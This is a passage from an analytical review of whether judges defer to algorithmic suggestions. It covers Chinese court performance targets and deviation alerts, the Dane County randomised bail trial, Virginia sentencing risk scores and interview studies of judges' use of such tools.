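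On this view, judges conform because departing from a suggestion takes extra time, requires someone's approval or counts against them, whether or not the suggestion has influenced their thinking. Judge Bennett's proposal that judges note a tentative sentence before they see the official range might reduce anchoring, but it would not stop a judge who had written down six months from adopting a different suggested sentence to avoid those consequences.

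The assessment of evidence may still suffer in the long run. A judge who expects to end up at nine months has little reason to spend an hour deciding whether six would be fairer. After enough alerts, the judge might read each file mainly to find reasons for the predicted sentence, which would displace the judge's own assessment of the evidence even without anchoring.

### How courts score judges

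Performance targets for judges mostly concern speed and whether their judgments are upheld when challenged. The last column of the table gives the reasoning behind the conformity view, not measured effects.

| Target | What lowers a judge's score | Why the suggested outcome may look safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | Spending longer on each case than colleagues do | A ready-made outcome or draft saves time |
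| Time limits | Extensions and old unresolved cases | Explaining a departure could push a case past its deadline |
| Appeals | Losing parties who refuse to accept the result | Parties may be less inclined to challenge a result that matches earlier cases |
| Reversals | A higher court that changes the judgment or orders a new trial | Judges in the higher court may consult the same database |

China ties such numbers closely to judges' careers. All its courts appraise their judges, and the law on judges provides for rewards and punishments based on the results, according to China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019). People in the courts call the system a conductor's "baton".

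The legal scholar Fan Chuanming (樊, 2025) gives the most detailed account in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges. Appraisal results affect a judge's rank, bonus and awards, and whether the judge keeps the post. Some results can cost a judge the annual performance bonus or prevent the year from counting towards promotion.

Fan also traced how one local court turned a court-wide target into targets for each judge. The court wanted to reduce the number of proceedings it takes to resolve a dispute, and its goal for 2023 was an average of no more than 1.42 proceedings per dispute. Appeals and retrials each add a proceeding, so the managers gave every judge annual targets for the share of judgments that parties accepted without appealing, the share that led to petitions for retrial, and the share that losing parties obeyed voluntarily. Judges who missed the targets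 lost points in the year-end appraisal and could no longer win awards.

A few cases can decide whether a judge meets such a target. In 2025, parties appealed 2.88% of first-instance civil and commercial cases in China, according to Feng's (冯, 2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*. At that rate, a judge who decided 200 such cases would expect about six appeals, and each additional appeal would raise the judge's appeal rate by half a percentage point.

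In a dispute over which of two witnesses is lying, the loser may appeal no matter how carefully the judge weighed the testimony. Fan points out that whether a case should be appealed depends on its particular facts, which appear mainly in the evidence and which no overall statistic captures. Fan worries that judges under pressure will neglect those facts and try to meet the target instead. Targets would then directly affect how judges assess evidence, but Fan infers this from the incentives and does not measure it.

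There is better evidence that judges and courts respond to targets in general. Fan cites research on courts that set internal deadlines of two-thirds of the legal limit for ordinary procedure and half the limit for simplified procedure. Some judges begin a case under the simplified procedure, which lets them skip steps, and then convert it to the ordinary one to gain time. Gu Peidong (顾), in *人民法院改革取向的审视与思考*, describes courts that complain of heavy caseloads while raising their own totals by splitting up cases they could have heard together. A manager told Fan that judges were already chasing the numbers.

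These tactics support the premise that targets change behaviour, but they also show that judges can improve their scores without following software.

The rewards may be too small to explain much of judges' conformity. Another of Fan's interviewees, who worked in trial management, estimated that the court's best performers earned about 1,000 yuan a year more than its worst, an incentive that "约等于没有" ("is about the same as none"). Colleagues often took turns receiving honours, and promotion depended on too many things besides performance. However, Fan interviewed court presidents, division heads and managers, and a manager who finds the incentives weak may misjudge how they feel to someone at risk of losing a post.

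### The time a departure takes

Even without a bonus or a penalty, a judge with too many cases may follow suggestions to save time. For example, a hypothetical judge with 20 cases due in a 40-hour week has two hours for each. The software suggests an outcome in every case. Accepting it takes no extra time, but departing from it requires a written explanation and a conversation with a supervisor, which together take 1.5 hours.

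If the judge departs in five cases, the extra work takes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 hours. At two hours per case, that is the time for 3.75 cases, so the judge will finish only 16 of the 20 and make a start on the next. Alternatively, the judge could work 47.5 hours, or finish all 20 by cutting the time for each from 120 minutes to 97.5:

time per case = (hours available − departures × extra hours per departure) / cases due = (40 − 5 × 1.5) / 20 = 1.625 hours

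In the last of these, the five departures leave the judge less time for the evidence of the parties in the other 15 cases too.

The problem would remain under a somewhat lower target. If the court required only 18 cases, the judge would need 36 hours and have four left, enough for two departures. A judge who disagreed with the software in five cases could contest only two, presumably those in which the suggestion seemed most clearly wrong. The other three defendants would receive sentences that the judge thinks are mistaken.

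The calculation assumes that agreeing with a suggestion takes no extra time. If the court required judges to explain acceptances as well as rejections, the difference in time would mostly disappear, though every case would take longer. The calculation also assumes that every explanation takes the same time, whereas a real judge might write the third faster than the first. But the example shows that a court can discourage judges from departing from suggestions without forbidding them to do so.

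### Searches and alerts in Chinese courts

Chinese courts accepted about 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8% more than in 2024 (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*). The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, says that artificial intelligence only assists judges, who alone are responsible for their decisions. The court has also built a single online platform for the courts that allows supervision of each case from start to finish.

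Part of the pressure to conform comes from compulsory searches for similar cases. Since July 2020, judges have had to search when a case goes to the adjudication committee (a group of senior judges who can decide difficult cases), when a court president or division head is supervising it, when the law is unclear or has been applied inconsistently, or when a search seems necessary for some other reason. Judges must "consult and follow" the Guiding Cases that the Supreme People's Court selects, but they may choose whether to rely on other similar cases.

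Most search results are therefore formally only a reference, but Fan explains why they may influence judges more in practice. A judge who does not follow the approach taken in similar cases may have to ask a court leader to supervise, or submit the case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the adjudication committee. The specialist judges' advice is not binding, but the committee's decision is.

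Deviation alerts add to this pressure once the judge has written a draft, and other warnings can appear earlier. Courts insert instructions into the software at particular stages of a case, and if a judge departs from them, the software prompts a court leader to step in. The instructions include the law, model cases and the court's own accumulated advice.

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) uses official reports to study a court platform in the southwestern city of Yibin that records every action a judge takes. When the platform detects a problem such as a missed deadline, it can freeze the case. The judge must then report to a court leader, who can release the case after a review. These freezes enforce procedure, so a judge who meets every deadline could presumably impose an unusual sentence without causing one. A separate function identifies politically or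 legally sensitive cases and sends them to court leaders. These include cases that may conflict with the court's earlier decisions, so an unusual outcome can itself lead to a supervisor's involvement.

In Jiangxi province, a platform notifies first-instance judges when a higher court reverses them and invites them to respond. The provincial court reported that first-instance judges were reluctant to object and that higher-court judges disliked it when they did. Papagianneas adds that local courts hate reversals, which lower their ranking. This is useful evidence of deference within the court hierarchy, though to other judges rather than to software.

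Software meant to help judges can also add to the monitoring. Jiangxi built another tool, the "judge e-assistant", to reduce judges' workload by suggesting laws and similar cases and producing routine documents. *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) reports that the tool also records the decisions made at each step, and that managers can use those records for supervision. The records therefore show when a judge using the tool ignored its suggestions.

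Managers can watch the data without the judge knowing when they look. Fan calls this arrangement lopsided because the judge is always visible to managers, and argues that it leads judges to censor themselves. One court's platform colours the names of judges who miss their targets.

Human review has grown as well. Reforms after 2013 stopped court leaders from signing off on judgments in cases they had not heard. In 2023 the Supreme People's Court partly restored the practice, and judges must now submit many drafts for review before they can issue them. The People's Court Daily's *护航改革发展稳定，思想领航法治征程* (2026) reports that the number of cases leaders reviewed equalled 37.4% of those closed in the same period, and that the parties accepted the judgment without appealing in 97.9% of the reviewed cases. Feng's appeal rate implies a similar share for civil and commercial cases in general, so the 97.9%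 figure does little to show whether review improves judgments.

Judges may also fear punishment for mistakes. Under regulations that the Supreme People's Court (2026) adopted in September, judges are responsible for their work for life. They face discipline for intentional breaches of duty and for gross negligence with serious consequences, such as an error about the facts or evidence that leads to a wrong and seriously harmful result. The grounds listed for trial work do not include ignoring a software suggestion, though the lists end with catch-all clauses. The rules could encourage independence, because a judge who copies a wrong suggestion remains liable for it. But a cautious judge may still feel safer making the same mistake as the software. Fear of blame can have this effect without any formal target, as it may have in Kentucky.

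### Luo's fieldwork and "multiple-choice justice"

In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, the legal scholar Jiajun Luo makes the strongest claims about how these systems affect judges. Luo combined fieldwork with document analysis, and concentrates on compulsory searches, deviation alerts and software that drafts whole judgments. A provincial high court told Luo that the change was from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

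Luo found that court authorities, not the law, often define which cases count as similar. Some platforms propose a correction when a draft differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Judges who want to keep the draft must justify it to the court's leaders before proceeding. Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning, because only judges who reject a correction have to explain their decision.

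Judges at one court in Jiangsu province said that their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice". It could produce a judgment from the facts to the verdict using preset templates, and it left judges little room to add their own views before the text became final. The judges were describing only that platform, though the phrase has spread as a summary of "smart courts", China's programme of court automation. Their complaint also differs from the argument about targets, because a template may leave out an unpopular outcome that a judge with a quota could still choose by spending more time on the case.

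Luo goes further and reports that judges start with a recommended outcome and look for precedents to justify it, instead of reasoning from the facts. That would be a clear case of displacement, and if it is common, it does harm in many more cases than the few in which an alert appears.

Interviews are a good way to learn why judges behave as they do. Court statistics can show that a judge changed a draft after an alert, but not whether the judge was persuaded, tired or afraid of a supervisor. Judges can also describe consequences that no official document mentions, such as an awkward conversation with a division head. When several judges in a court independently complain about the same template, that is good reason to think it is restrictive.

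It is much harder to learn from interviews how often any of this happens. Luo does not say how many judges were interviewed or how they were chosen. The interviews may exaggerate the problem if judges with grievances were more willing to talk, or hide it if judges in a closely monitored system avoided criticising it. The German dice experiment also suggests that judges cannot reliably say what the sentence would have been without the software.

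### The evaluation indicators in 2026

The Supreme People's Court has tried to relax its targets before. In December 2014 it cancelled performance rankings of courts and turned most targets into reference data, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators*. It kept only the case-resolution targets that the law makes compulsory. It also opposed refusing new cases at the end of the year to protect the closure rate. He Fan, a judge on the court's research staff, welcomed the change but observed that some local leaders were still pressing judges to work overtime to close cases.

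Rankings and targets later returned. The present national indicators took effect in January 2024 and numbered 26 that summer. By July 2026 there were 16, and on 28 July the Supreme People's Court announced a cut to 11 (*梳理问题 研判态势 优简指标 狠抓落实*, 2026). The new set, which followed a two-month trial, keeps the "reasonable ranges" within which courts should fall and gives courts in similar regions an average for comparison.

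Having fewer indicators may not reduce the pressure on judges. The Supreme People's Court said the revision set higher standards and stricter requirements, and it told lower courts to connect the evaluation of cases with the appraisal of staff. Earlier in July, its *上半年数据会商，抓显绩更重潜绩* (2026) had announced that the courts were meeting every indicator with a set range. A court inside its range has less reason to push its judges harder. But the Supreme People's Court plans to adjust the ranges as results improve, so a court could fall outside next year's range even if its own results do not get worse.

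The court's leaders know that appraisal can become a burden. They call the indicators a "health check", and in the Supreme People's Court's *科学考核* (2026) its president, Zhang Jun, asked for appraisals that would not add to the work of lower courts. In the same speech, he also asked for the results to count more in selecting and managing staff. The court already uses results this way with its own employees. One of its civil divisions treats long-open cases as a "hard indicator", according to the People's Court Daily's *把政绩成色考准考实* (2026).

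Neither of the July announcements mentions agreement with software as an indicator. If Chinese judges conform because of targets, they probably do so for indirect reasons, such as saving time or avoiding a reversal, and not because anyone counts how often they accept a suggestion.

### Quotas and workload outside China

Other countries also set targets for judges. From October 2018 the US Department of Justice, which employs immigration judges, expected each one to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of their decisions sent back on appeal. That is nearly three cases per working day, in hearings that often depend on whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. The department suspended the quotas in 2021. The quotas show that a government can put numerical pressure on judges whose main task is to assess credibility, but they are not evidence about whether judges conform to software,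 because immigration judges had no program suggesting decisions.

Brazil has both the targets and the software. Its National Council of Justice sets annual goals for the courts, including one to decide more new cases than arrive. Ferrari and colleagues put the average Brazilian judge's output at 8.6 final rulings per working day, which leaves about 56 minutes for each in an eight-hour day with no hearings or meetings. A judge in Rio de Janeiro who is short of time can ask the ASSIS program for a draft. Judges with the longest backlogs probably edit those drafts more lightly, but confirming this would require comparing the drafts with the final rulings at different caseloads.

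Research on automation in other jobs offers some support. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people in a flight simulator to monitor an automated system for failures. Those who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many failures if the system had been consistently reliable until then. People who had no other task caught nearly all of them. An overworked judge who has seen 50 accurate drafts might likewise miss an error in the next one. But a judge has the whole file and can reread it, while the participants had to notice a failure as it happened.

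Heavy workload seems more likely to reduce checking in this way than to strengthen anchoring, because time limits had a weak effect in Röseler and colleagues' experiments.

### From incentives to agreement

A researcher would have to change the monitoring and keep the software the same to show that monitoring makes judges agree with the software. A court could alert all its judges when they depart from the software's suggestion, but report the alerts to supervisors in only half its divisions, chosen at random. If judges matched the software in 80% of cases where alerts stayed private and in 90% where supervisors saw them, monitoring would account for the ten-point difference.

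Neither Luo nor Fan offers such a comparison, and Papagianneas states that the official reports on Jiangxi and Yibin describe how courts designed the systems, not how judges behave under them. Direct evidence shows that the targets and alerts exist, that results can affect careers, that judges manipulate the numbers, and that some judges feel constrained. The claim that all this makes judges agree with the software more often is an inference from those facts.

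Research that Fan cites makes the inference more plausible. Before leaders' review returned in 2023, Chinese judges were supposed to tell court leaders when they had a sensitive case, but the research found that some kept quiet because supervision would delay the case and hurt their closure rate. Those judges were avoiding a procedural step to meet a target, as the conformity view predicts. With an automatic alert, judges can no longer avoid the step by keeping quiet, and the easiest way to avoid it is to write a judgment that does not set off the alert.

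Yet some judges seek supervision. Fan describes panels that sent cases to the adjudication committee when they did not have to, apparently so that the committee would share the responsibility. Judges who want to share responsibility in this way might welcome an alert, because it gives them a reason to pass a difficult decision upwards.

The pattern of sentences could help distinguish conformity from anchoring. Suppose an alert appears whenever a sentence differs from the predicted nine months by more than two months. A judge who privately favours six months can avoid the alert by choosing seven. If many judges do this, sentences will pile up at seven and eleven months, with few just outside those limits. Judges who feel strongly enough to explain themselves will still impose three months or fifteen. Anchoring should also draw sentences towards nine months, but it gives no reason to expect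 a pile-up at the alert's limits.

### Targets without conformity, and the case for consistency

Sceptics reply that targets do not always make judges conform. The rewards may be trivial, as Fan's interviewee thought. Judges may ignore the software, and the Jiangxi court admitted that some local courts were not using its platform diligently. Targets may also conflict. A judge who accepts every suggestion will close cases quickly but may provoke appeals from parties who think nobody listened to them. Where appeals count heavily, a careful and unusual judgment that both sides accept could help the judge's score more than a typical one.

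Monitoring can also protect judges. Under China's older system, court leaders could influence a case through private instructions that left no record, and Papagianneas links that secrecy to corruption and improper interference. Yibin's rules forbid leaders to give oral instructions and require them to act through the platform, which records what they do. Judges there may find it easier to resist private pressure from superiors, though they may also be less free to depart from earlier cases.

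Courts also have good reason to want similar decisions in similar cases. Two people who steal the same kind of phone in the same circumstances shouldn't receive three months and nine months because they appeared before different judges. An alert might reveal that a judge has misread the statute or is unusually harsh towards certain defendants. If the judge then changes the sentence, agreement with the software has increased for a reason most people would approve of. A high agreement rate in a monitored court therefore doesn't by itself show that monitoring has done harm.

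Fan accepts consistency as an aim but distinguishes two kinds. In the first, judges explain the principle behind earlier decisions and apply it to the new case, which may lead them to a different result. In the second, managers use reviews and appraisals to align results with current policy. An alert that compares only outcomes encourages the second kind, because a judge can clear it by changing the sentence without changing the reasoning.

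Consistency also depends on getting the facts right. Two assault cases may look identical in a database, with the same charge, injury and criminal record, even though the only eyewitness in one of them lied. The software can treat them as similar only because its data do not include the lie. If the judge has noticed it, consistency requires a different outcome, and the judge should not have to take time from two other cases to say so.

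## The view that judges keep their own judgment

Sceptics of the anchoring and conformity accounts argue that judges don't defer to risk tools. American courts have used these tools for more than twenty years, long enough to see whether decisions shifted sharply toward the software's advice after the tools arrived, as they should have if judges deferred to it. In the courts that researchers have studied most closely, decisions moved only a little, and judges went on rejecting the advice in a large share of cases.

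Sceptics also have a reason to expect weaker anchoring in court than in the laboratory. The lawyers in the German dice experiment had a short file and a number. A bail judge has a police affidavit, with two lawyers and a defendant in the room, and may have heard hundreds of similar cases. The judge may also have reached a view before looking at the score.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state this position most fully. They conclude from their review that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much or use them as mental shortcuts, and think this should calm fears of automation bias. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reaches a similar conclusion, and attributes the tools' small impact on money bail and detention to judges frequently ignoring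 the recommendations.

The studies behind these conclusions vary in quality. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Some of the unchanged predictions may have already matched the advice, so the 7% figure doesn't show how often people resisted it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies of working courts, which found what they call small reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That ratio would lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%, which is not obviously small. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

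Courts often adopt a risk tool along with other reforms, which is one reason its effect is hard to isolate. Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced one in 2017. Around the same time, it shortened the wait for a first hearing, cut back on drug tests and began texting defendants about their court dates. A researcher who compared jail numbers before and after 2017 could not have told which of these changes mattered, so county officials agreed to a randomised trial.

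### The trial in Dane County

The trial took place at bail hearings, where a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses mainly between a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond lets the defendant leave jail without paying. Cash bail requires a deposit before release, and Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond companies to lend the money.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered each case as it entered the system. Staff gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout from the Public Safety Assessment if the number was even, and the software blocked the printout if it was odd. The printout rated the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flagged any elevated risk of a new violent crime. It also included a recommended outcome from a separate formula that combined the scores with the county's own policies and resources.

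Two overlapping teams analysed data from the first year. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, counted only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. The commissioner had the printout in 948 of them and not in the other 943. Each group had 705 signature bonds. On average, the printout made decisions neither harsher nor more lenient.

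Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then tested whether the printout helped the commissioner tell risky defendants from safe ones. They counted two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss court. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

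Nobody can observe false positives directly, because a defendant who receives cash bail never shows what they would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation offers a way round this. The share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups, and each of them receives either a signature bond or cash bail. If the printout puts more of them on signature bonds, it must put fewer of them on cash bail, by the same amount:

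change in false positives = −(change in the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and behave well)

Imai and colleagues report that without the printout, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it. False positives for new crimes therefore fell by 0.7 percentage points, and false negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two error rates fell by less than two points, but the margin of error on this simple comparison is about seven points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for differences among defendants. They found no significant change in errors for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

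They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the recommendation every time. Since nobody had done that, they could calculate only a range of possible results, but it was narrow enough to be useful. Using the tool alone would have led to cash bail for more people who did not need it. For violent crime, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the commissioner's. Sceptics can therefore argue that the commissioner was right to keep some independence from the software.

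### Agreement and influence

When the commissioner had the printout, he or she departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases. Many of the decisions in the other 75.5% would have been the same without the printout, so they can't all be attributed to the software.

The trial shows how many such cases there were. Staff calculated a recommendation for every defendant, including those whose commissioner never saw it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare the hidden recommendations with the decisions. They matched in 69.9% of cases. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the tool when they could see it, but in the trial's data that is the rate for cases in which they could not.)

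The tool recommended a signature bond in 63.5% of the cases without a printout, so a judge who gave everyone a signature bond without opening a file would have agreed with it that often.

The table separates the cases by what the tool recommended, using the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| Recommendation | Decisions that matched, printout hidden | Decisions that matched, printout shown | Difference |
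|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 points |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 points |

Seeing the recommendation raised the agreement rate by 5.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect is probably between about two and ten points. Out of every 100 decisions made after the commissioner saw a recommendation, about 75 matched it, and about 70 of those would have matched it anyway. This is the best evidence for the sceptics' view because it comes from real hearings and the commissioner had no control over the comparison.

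The same figures look less reassuring as a share of the cases in which the software could have made a difference. Where the commissioner would have agreed with the tool anyway, the printout had nothing to change. The commissioner would have disagreed in about 30.1% of cases, and the printout removed some of those disagreements:

share of disagreements removed = (75.5 − 69.9) / (100 − 69.9) = 5.6 / 30.1 = 0.19

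Nearly one in five disagreements disappeared, assuming the printout never pushed the commissioner away from the recommendation. If it sometimes did, the 5.6 points understate how many decisions it changed, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The table also shows how the number of signature bonds could stay at 705. With the printout, the commissioner imposed cash bail more often on defendants for whom the tool recommended it and less often on the others. These shifts almost exactly offset each other, so a county official who looked only at how many people received cash bail would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

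In Wu and Lin's comparison of acceptance rates in Shanghai, prosecutors may have chosen which cases to run through the software. In Dane County, the case number determined which cases got a printout, so the 5.6-point difference can be attributed to the printout with much more confidence.

Later results confirm that the commissioner responded to the tool. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final report, which followed defendants for two years. They found modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received signature bonds when the printout was hidden and 45% when it was available. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. This 13-point drop is much larger than the average effect,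 but Danser and colleagues chose this group as an example, and the effect at other scores may have been smaller.

These shifts had no measurable effect on what defendants did. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and neither missed court dates nor days in jail changed significantly. Danser and colleagues offer two explanations that do not require the commissioner to have ignored the tool, which weakens this result as evidence for the sceptics. First, the scores did not separate risky from safe defendants very well in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, bail seemed to deter few people. They estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, a commissioner could have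 followed the tool in every case without changing the crime rate much.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges have aims besides predicting what a defendant will do. A study of Virginia by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac suggests these aims limit how far judges will follow a risk score. Virginia introduced its risk-scoring tool in 2003 to help judges identify low-risk people they could keep out of prison.

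The tool led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But judges departed from its advice in a consistent way, most clearly for young defendants. Young people reoffend more than older people, so youth raises a risk score. Judges have also long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who gives a short sentence to a high-risk 19-year-old may fully accept the prediction and still think a long sentence would be unfair.

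That is a good example of what sceptics mean by judges keeping their own judgment. The software estimated the risk of future crime, and the judge then decided what the defendant deserved. If judges had always followed the advice, the largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

Other departures are harder to defend. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the study, marital status and employment also predicted departures toward leniency, but black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the advice implied. The reviewers suspect that racial bias among judges explains this. A judge who departs from the software's advice can therefore protect or harm a defendant, depending on the judge's own views and biases.

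The tool's influence also seems to have faded, as Stevenson and Doleac found signs that judges used the scores less over time. The researchers inferred this from sentencing patterns and did not watch judges read the scores, but it is some of the only long-run evidence available. It counts against the idea that dependence on software inevitably grows, which someone worried about automation bias might expect if judges check the software less as they get used to it.

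### Judges who ignore scores, or choose among them

Many judges in Pennsylvania seem not to have used the state's sentencing tool at all, which is separate from the one its parole board uses. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials there and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the sentencing tool. Some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes the lack of use less to distrust of algorithms than to how the courts were organised. Counties had their own habits about background reports on defendants, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges.

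This is strong evidence that judges who are given software will not necessarily defer to it. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a tool they found useful, because judges who never look at a score cannot anchor on it.

Sino Esthappan, in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), interviewed judges in several American criminal courts and found that they used pretrial scores selectively. They might cite a score that supported the decision they wanted to make, use one to get through a routine hearing quickly, and discount one that seemed to miss what was serious about a case. On this account, judges control the software, at least in the cases they care about most. But a judge who cites a score only when it is convenient can make a personal decision look like a technical one. And if judges rely on scores to speed up routine hearings, the software has the most influence on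 cases they don't examine closely.

Neither set of interviews can show how often a score changed a decision. Judges may also prefer to present themselves as independent or, like the lawyers in the dice experiment, may not notice that a number has influenced them.

A study outside the courts avoids this problem by relying on what people did rather than what they said. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the workers' decisions with the corrected scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They overrode it even when this required a supervisor's approval.

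The workers did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores did not fit what they had learned about the family. The opposite happened in the online COMPAS experiment with altered scores. The results probably differed because the call workers had a lot of other information about each case. Judges in a contested case resemble the call workers in this respect, though a judge with two hours to read a thick file might not.

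The study is also relevant to the conformity view, because the workers corrected errors even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But their supervision differed from that of a Chinese judge whose appraisal may suffer if too many parties appeal, and they were not deciding a finished case.

### One commissioner

An important limit of the Dane County trial is that its 1,891 cases involved very few judges. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings. The trial therefore provides good evidence about how Hanson responded to the printout. A newly appointed commissioner might have followed it much more closely, and a judge who shared the Pennsylvania judges' opinion of such tools might not have read it.

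Hanson told the researchers that the software was "the best tool I have" and believed that it improved his decisions. Even so, he did not always follow it, which helps the sceptics' case. When a researcher asked how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished". The final report found no such effect.

Hanson first read the printout's score for missing court and the record behind it, then checked for pending cases and looked at the score for new crimes. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on good evidence and suspected that it came from a rushed debate about community standards. A trial that appears to test a suggested outcome may therefore have mostly tested the effect of a risk score and a summary of the defendant's record. If Hanson had trusted the recommendation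 as much as the scores, the effect might have been larger.

He also thought he had become better at guessing the scores when the printout was missing. If he was right, the tool influenced some decisions in the comparison group too, and the difference between the groups understates its effect. Imai and colleagues checked for a related problem by testing whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with a printout on the previous hearing date. They found no sign of this, but the test could have detected only a fairly large effect and was not designed to detect slow learning over many months.

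The printout also affected the rest of the hearing. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner often encouraged the lawyers to refer to it or to explain why they were asking for something else. If a hearing was about to end and nobody had mentioned it, a court employee frequently did. The printout may therefore have produced part of the 5.6-point effect by influencing what the lawyers told Hanson, much as the prosecutor's demand in one German experiment influenced the judge through the defence.

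Elsewhere in the same courthouse system, judges who later reviewed a defendant's bail could consult the printouts, but few did, so the printouts had little chance to influence them. Nicholas McNamara, one of the judges who consulted them, looked at the scores and the record behind them but paid little attention to the recommendation.

### What an average can hide

A tool with a small average effect can still have large effects on a few defendants. On 25 May 2018, during the trial of the tool, another Dane County commissioner, Brian Asmus, heard the case of a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. In one, the man was accused of punching his fiancée and taking her phone as she called for help. He had also missed a court date. According to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the tool recommended a signature bond with no conditions.

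Asmus listened to both lawyers and called the decision "a close call". He then ordered a signature bond, saying that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" (Associated Press, 2019). He seems to have weighed the case himself, found it nearly even and used the software to break the tie. A sceptic could fairly say that he kept his own judgment. But if the tool had recommended cash bail, the man might have stayed in jail. A tool that mattered only in close cases would barely change average outcomes, but it could decide what happened to the people in those cases.

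Averages can also combine groups that the software affects in opposite ways. In the counts that Imai and colleagues report, the share of women who received signature bonds rose from 79.1% without the printout to 83.8% with it, while the share of men fell from 73.6% to 71.8%. Among defendants aged 29 to 35, bail above $1,000 rose from 14 of 211 cases without the printout to 28 of 212 with it. Imai and colleagues are right to call such patterns suggestive, because only 400 of the defendants were women and a researcher who checks enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. But the lack of an overall change does not rule these effects out.

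The way researchers classify decisions can also hide changes. Ben-Michael and colleagues classified every decision as either a signature bond or cash bail. If the printout led the commissioner to set bail at $500 instead of $2,000, their analysis would record no change, although the difference could determine whether the defendant went home. This is a serious gap in a study of anchoring. Greiner and colleagues did look at amounts in the interim report, and found that bail types and amounts varied less when the commissioner had the printout. They describe this effect as strong. One would expect less variation if the tool drew decisions toward a common point, but also if it gave the commissioner better information and so made him more consistent.

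A judge who departs from software may still be relying on someone else. In Dane County, if the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older American study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In such a court, the software might have little influence because judges already follow the prosecutor. Low agreement with the software would then be poor evidence that judges assess cases independently.

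### Beyond American risk scores

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and concerns tools that sum up a few facts about a defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their review is not systematic and that researchers have studied only a few tools in a few places. They covered mainly English-language studies from 2010 to 2025 and excluded software that retrieves cases or generates documents. Their conclusion therefore does not extend to China's deviation alerts or to draft judgments in Rio de Janeiro and Los Angeles.

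Those tools differ from a risk score in ways that could make judges more likely to follow them. One difference is when the judge sees the suggestion. Hanson had usually read the charges and the police affidavit before the hearing, and he looked at the printout as he reread them. A judge who opens a case file and finds a finished draft has not had that chance to form a view first.

Software that drafts judgments also covers more of the decision than a risk score does. A judge who sees a score of 5 out of 6 must still decide how much risk is tolerable, what the defendant deserves and what to order, and the Virginia judges used that freedom to be lenient with young defendants. A draft judgment already contains answers to those questions and reasons for them. A judge might correct one of the reasons without reconsidering the result.

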